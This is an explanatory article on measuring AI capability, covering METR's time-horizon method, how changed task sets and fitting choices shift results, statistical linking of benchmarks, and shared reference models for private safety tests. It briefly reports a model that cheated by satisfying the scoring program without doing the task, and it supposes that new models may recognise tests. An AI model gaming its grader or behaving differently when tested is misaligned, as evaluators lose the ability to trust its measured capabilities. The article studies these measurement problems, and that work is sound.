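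### Human hours as the unit

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and times them on its tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. When METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.

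Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task and P is the model's probability of success. The slope b sets how fast P falls each time t doubles. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

For example, a model with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6 has a 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%, probability of succeeding at a one-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than its horizon. For a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer, the probability is 23%. The model reaches 80% success on tasks ln 4 / 0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than four hours, so its 80% time horizon is about 48 minutes.

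METR (2026) warns that the time horizon isn't how long an AI can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of solving each two-hour task. METR found that, of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

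If human time worked perfectly as a unit, METR could replace every task and still report results on the same scale of hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call the general idea "capability anchoring". The approach works only if human time predicts difficulty for AI in the same way on the old and new tasks. Sometimes human time hardly predicts difficulty at all. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time correlated only weakly with AI success.

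### The same models on a new set of tasks

In January 2026, METR replaced its first set of tasks with a larger one, called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228 and left 102 of the original tasks untouched. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect. METR (2026) didn't assume that the hours would carry over, and measured 14 of its 33 models again. Some of the results, in minutes:

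| Model | First set of tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models ranked in the same order on both sets of tasks, but the gaps between them changed a lot. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 version on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. If METR had run only new models on the new tasks, its chart would have compared GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new tasks with GPT-4's 8.5 minutes on the old ones, a ratio of 25, which matches neither result.

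Most of the new values lie within the old confidence intervals, which were wide. The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed from 110–1,268 minutes to 170–729 minutes. METR still thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would mean that version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity.

METR also separated the effect of the tasks from the effect of the software, which the Terminal-Bench team couldn't do because it changed everything at once in version 4.0. METR ran five models on the old tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. Opus 4.5's time horizon was 289 minutes in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect, and the new tasks raised it to 320. The overall gain of 31 minutes combines a loss of 19 from the software with a gain of 50 from the tasks, though chance could account for either. In a task-by-task comparison, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria.

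The other 19 models have no new values. Some were no longer available, some had been far behind the best models of their time, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the way they use tools. METR had already run the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks in the old software before the model was withdrawn.

METR's long-run trend keeps the old values for the three oldest models and joins them to the new values for later ones. On this stitched series, the horizon doubles every 196 days, the same as before. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the old values may be too high. Both versions of GPT-4 had horizons at least a third shorter on the new tasks, and if GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have dropped as much, the stitched line starts too high and understates the growth. For models released since 2023, all measured on the new tasks, the doubling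 time fell from 165 days to 131. METR describes this as 20% faster progress, but a doubling time about 20% shorter means a growth rate 26% higher.

### Changing the calculation

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve a little too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. METR (2026) reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction required no new runs because METR could recalculate every model's horizon from the saved results of the old ones.

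In the same post, METR tests how much other defensible choices change the horizon, mainly using Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, at about 12 hours. In one experiment, METR altered the model's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon dropped to 9 hours even though the record was strictly better. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and without them the curve can be steeper and fall to 50% success at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves reduced recent horizons by up to 35%.

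Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at this kind of work. A few tasks can therefore change a horizon by hours. *How to game the METR plot* similarly criticizes the first set for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models advanced during 2025. Running the same tasks more often adds little information, because a model's results on a task rarely vary. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases a model either passed all its attempts at a task or failed them all, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

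The human times are uncertain too. METR measured them for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried this uncertainty through to the final results. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes half as long as METR assumes, every horizon halves, so the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length would change the trend. METR may have put its best people on the hardest tasks,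 which could cause such an error, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

Ratios are thus safer to compare than hours, but equal ratios may still represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 models with a formula that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time humans take to do a task. In their fit, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the existing pattern, and METR's standard formula would not show whether difficulty rises more slowly or quickly for them.

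### Beyond the longest task

In its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. The set has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR's chart labels anything above 16 hours as unreliable.

METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show how unreliable such values can be. The model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored runs in which the model cheated by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task as intended. The lowest figure presumably comes from counting those runs as failures, and the highest from counting them as successes. The two higher figures are far longer than the longest task, so they are extrapolated from the shape of the curve.

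A small change in the success rate near the end of the range produces a large change in the horizon. With a slope of 0.6, a model that solves 40% of 30-hour tasks has a horizon of 19 hours. If reclassifying some runs raises that rate to 60%, the horizon becomes 48 hours. METR uses keyword searches and language models to flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them. The rule they use to classify runs is part of the scale, just like the tasks, so an older model's horizon is comparable with Sol's only if they apply the same rule to both.

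On 20 November 2026, METR published more results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about a working week and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand. Even if they are right, Astra's week can't be reliably compared with Opus 4.6's 12 hours without knowing Opus 4.6's horizon on the new tasks.

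Two groups can also measure different things in the same unit. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons for WeirdML, a separate benchmark of machine-learning tasks, from a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would need for each task without AI help. METR timed people, and let them use language models on some tasks. People finish sooner with that help, so the tasks count as shorter and any model that solves them gets a lower horizon. A two-hour horizon on one scale may be three hours on the other, and the only way to find out is to run the same models on both benchmarks.

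### Linking tests through shared models

Statistical linking starts from those shared models and can do without human times altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the slope, which depends on how widely the items vary in difficulty. The curve is the same as METR's, but with a benchmark's difficulty in place of a task's length. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

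Suppose an old test and a new one both have a slope of 1. Model X scored 73% on the old test and 50% on the new one. Model Y took only the new test and scored 73%.

1. A score of 73% means that C − D is 1, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) is 0.73. A score of 50% means that C − D is 0.
2. X is therefore 1 above the old test and level with the new one, so the new test is 1 harder than the old.
3. Y is 1 above the new test and thus 2 above the old one.
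4. Y's predicted score on the old test is 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 88%.

Adding the 23-point difference between X's two scores would have given Y 96% and a model with 80% on the new test an impossible 103%. The curve avoids this because each further step in capability adds fewer points as the score approaches 100%.

The prediction is less precise than either score because it combines the sampling errors of all three observed scores. With 200 items in each test, those errors alone give Y's predicted 88% a 95% interval from 81% to 92%.

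Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They required each model to have results on at least four benchmarks so that the data would overlap. Only differences in C and D matter, so the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same method in its Epoch Capabilities Index, with different units and continuously updated data.

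The linked scale agrees fairly well with METR's. Ho and colleagues converted one into the other with

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

which gives 181 minutes for GPT-5. METR measured 138 on its first set of tasks and 214 on its second.

### What the link assumes

With a single shared model, the calculation above works only because the two slopes are equal. If the old test's slope were 2 instead of 1, X's score of 73% would put its ability only 0.5 above the test's difficulty, Y's would be 1.5 above it, and Y's predicted score would rise from 88% to 95%. Estimating both slopes and difficulties requires at least two shared models of different ability. Shared questions can also link the tests. If both tests contain the same 50 questions, the results on those questions show how far apart two models are even when neither model took the other's test. METR had both kinds of link in January,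 with 14 shared models and 102 unchanged tasks.

A shared model also has to be equally well suited to both tests. Suppose X scored 73% on the old test but would have scored 62% if it hadn't seen some of the answers in training. The old test would then look easier than it is, and the link would predict 88% for an uncontaminated Y when the correct prediction is 82%. Using a better harness for one of the two runs would cause the same kind of error. Many of the scores Ho and colleagues collected from outside sources come from different harnesses, and the formula has no term for harness differences.

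The method also treats ability as a single number, which Ho and colleagues admit is false. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Averaging over many benchmarks hides such differences, but a link based only on a Claude model and a coding test would carry Claude's coding strength into every other comparison.

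The difficulty of a new test is hard to estimate at first, because when every model scores close to zero, a slightly harder test and a much harder one produce almost the same results. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

Anthropic and OpenAI now keep private versions of Epoch's index. METR's November report on Anthropic, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, found that scores on the company's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scores on OpenAI's version have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year on Epoch's own index since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских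 задач* (2026).

The difference between 16.4 and 14 doesn't show that OpenAI is progressing faster than the field. The two figures cover different periods, and a point on OpenAI's version is the same size as one of Epoch's only if both scales are anchored to the same models or benchmarks. Anthropic's ratio avoids the unit problem because it divides one rate by another on the same scale, but it still depends on which benchmarks Anthropic included and how it ran them.

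### Reference models for private safety tests

Suppose that company A's model scores 60% on A's secret biology test, and company B's model scores 60% on B's. On the logistic scale, each model's capability is 0.4 above its own test's difficulty. But adding 5 to both the capability of B's model and the difficulty of B's test, or subtracting 5 from both, leaves every predicted score unchanged. The scores are therefore equally consistent with B's model being far ahead of A's, level with it or far behind. Adding a thousand more items would only make the estimate of 0.4 more precise. Testing a hundred more of B's models on B's test wouldn't help either, because their capabilities would all shift along with the test's difficulty.

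The two companies' results can't be compared unless something connects them. Both companies could use the same items, or they could draw items at random from a common pool, as MLCommons did for the practice and hidden sets of AILuminate. One panel of human experts could also take both tests, though developers usually recruit their own experts. The cheapest option is probably for every developer to run the same reference models on its private tests.

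If an open model, R, scores 40% on A's test and 60% on B's, B's test is easier. With equal slopes, the formula fills in the scores that nobody measured:

| | A's test | B's test |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model R | 40% | 60% |
| A's model | 80% | 90% (predicted) |
| B's model | 64% (predicted) | 80% |

Both companies could report 80% in their system cards even though A's model was clearly more capable. To show the difference, each company would need to publish only one extra number and no test items.

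Open models are more practical here. A developer can run one on its own machines, so the secret items never leave the company, and both developers can confirm they used the same file by comparing hashes of the weights. The weights also never change, unlike AILuminate's reference system, which MLCommons replaces as small models get safer. A retired closed model could also work, but because only its owner can run it, the other company would have to send its items to a competitor's servers or use a secure enclave. The owner would also have to keep the old model available for years.

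However, open models may be too weak for the tests that matter most. If a reference model scores 50% on a 100-item test, developers can estimate the test's difficulty with a standard error of about 0.2 on the logistic scale. If it scores 2%, the error is about 0.7. Developers would need stronger reference models every year or so and would have to link each set to the previous one. Three links with an error of 0.2 each give a combined error of about 0.35, or roughly 9 percentage points on a score near 50%. Bias in the same direction at every link would add up faster.

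Elicitation is a bigger worry because a developer may want its model to look less dangerous. The link measures how far the new model is ahead of the reference model, so the developer could shrink the measured gap by tuning the reference carefully and its own model carelessly. An outside tester who runs both models could prevent this. The developers would also have to treat refusals the same way, or use versions of the models that don't refuse.

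The assumption that tests measure a single ability is plausible for two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. It looks doubtful for biology as a whole, because GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's new tests and worse on both retired ones. It is weaker still for tests of behaviour, because a model may resist one family of jailbreaks that its developer trained it on but not another. If the new closed models recognise tests and the old open ones don't, no set of reference scores can correct for the difference.

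Developers could check this assumption. With five reference models, they can leave one out, link the two tests through the other four, and predict the omitted model's score on B's test from its score on A's. Repeating this for each model gives five predictions to compare with real scores. If the predictions are off by 3 points, the link is good enough to show that A's model is ahead in the table above, where the gap is 10 points on one test and 16 on the other. If they are off by 20, the two tests measure different things, and the companies should report the scores separately.
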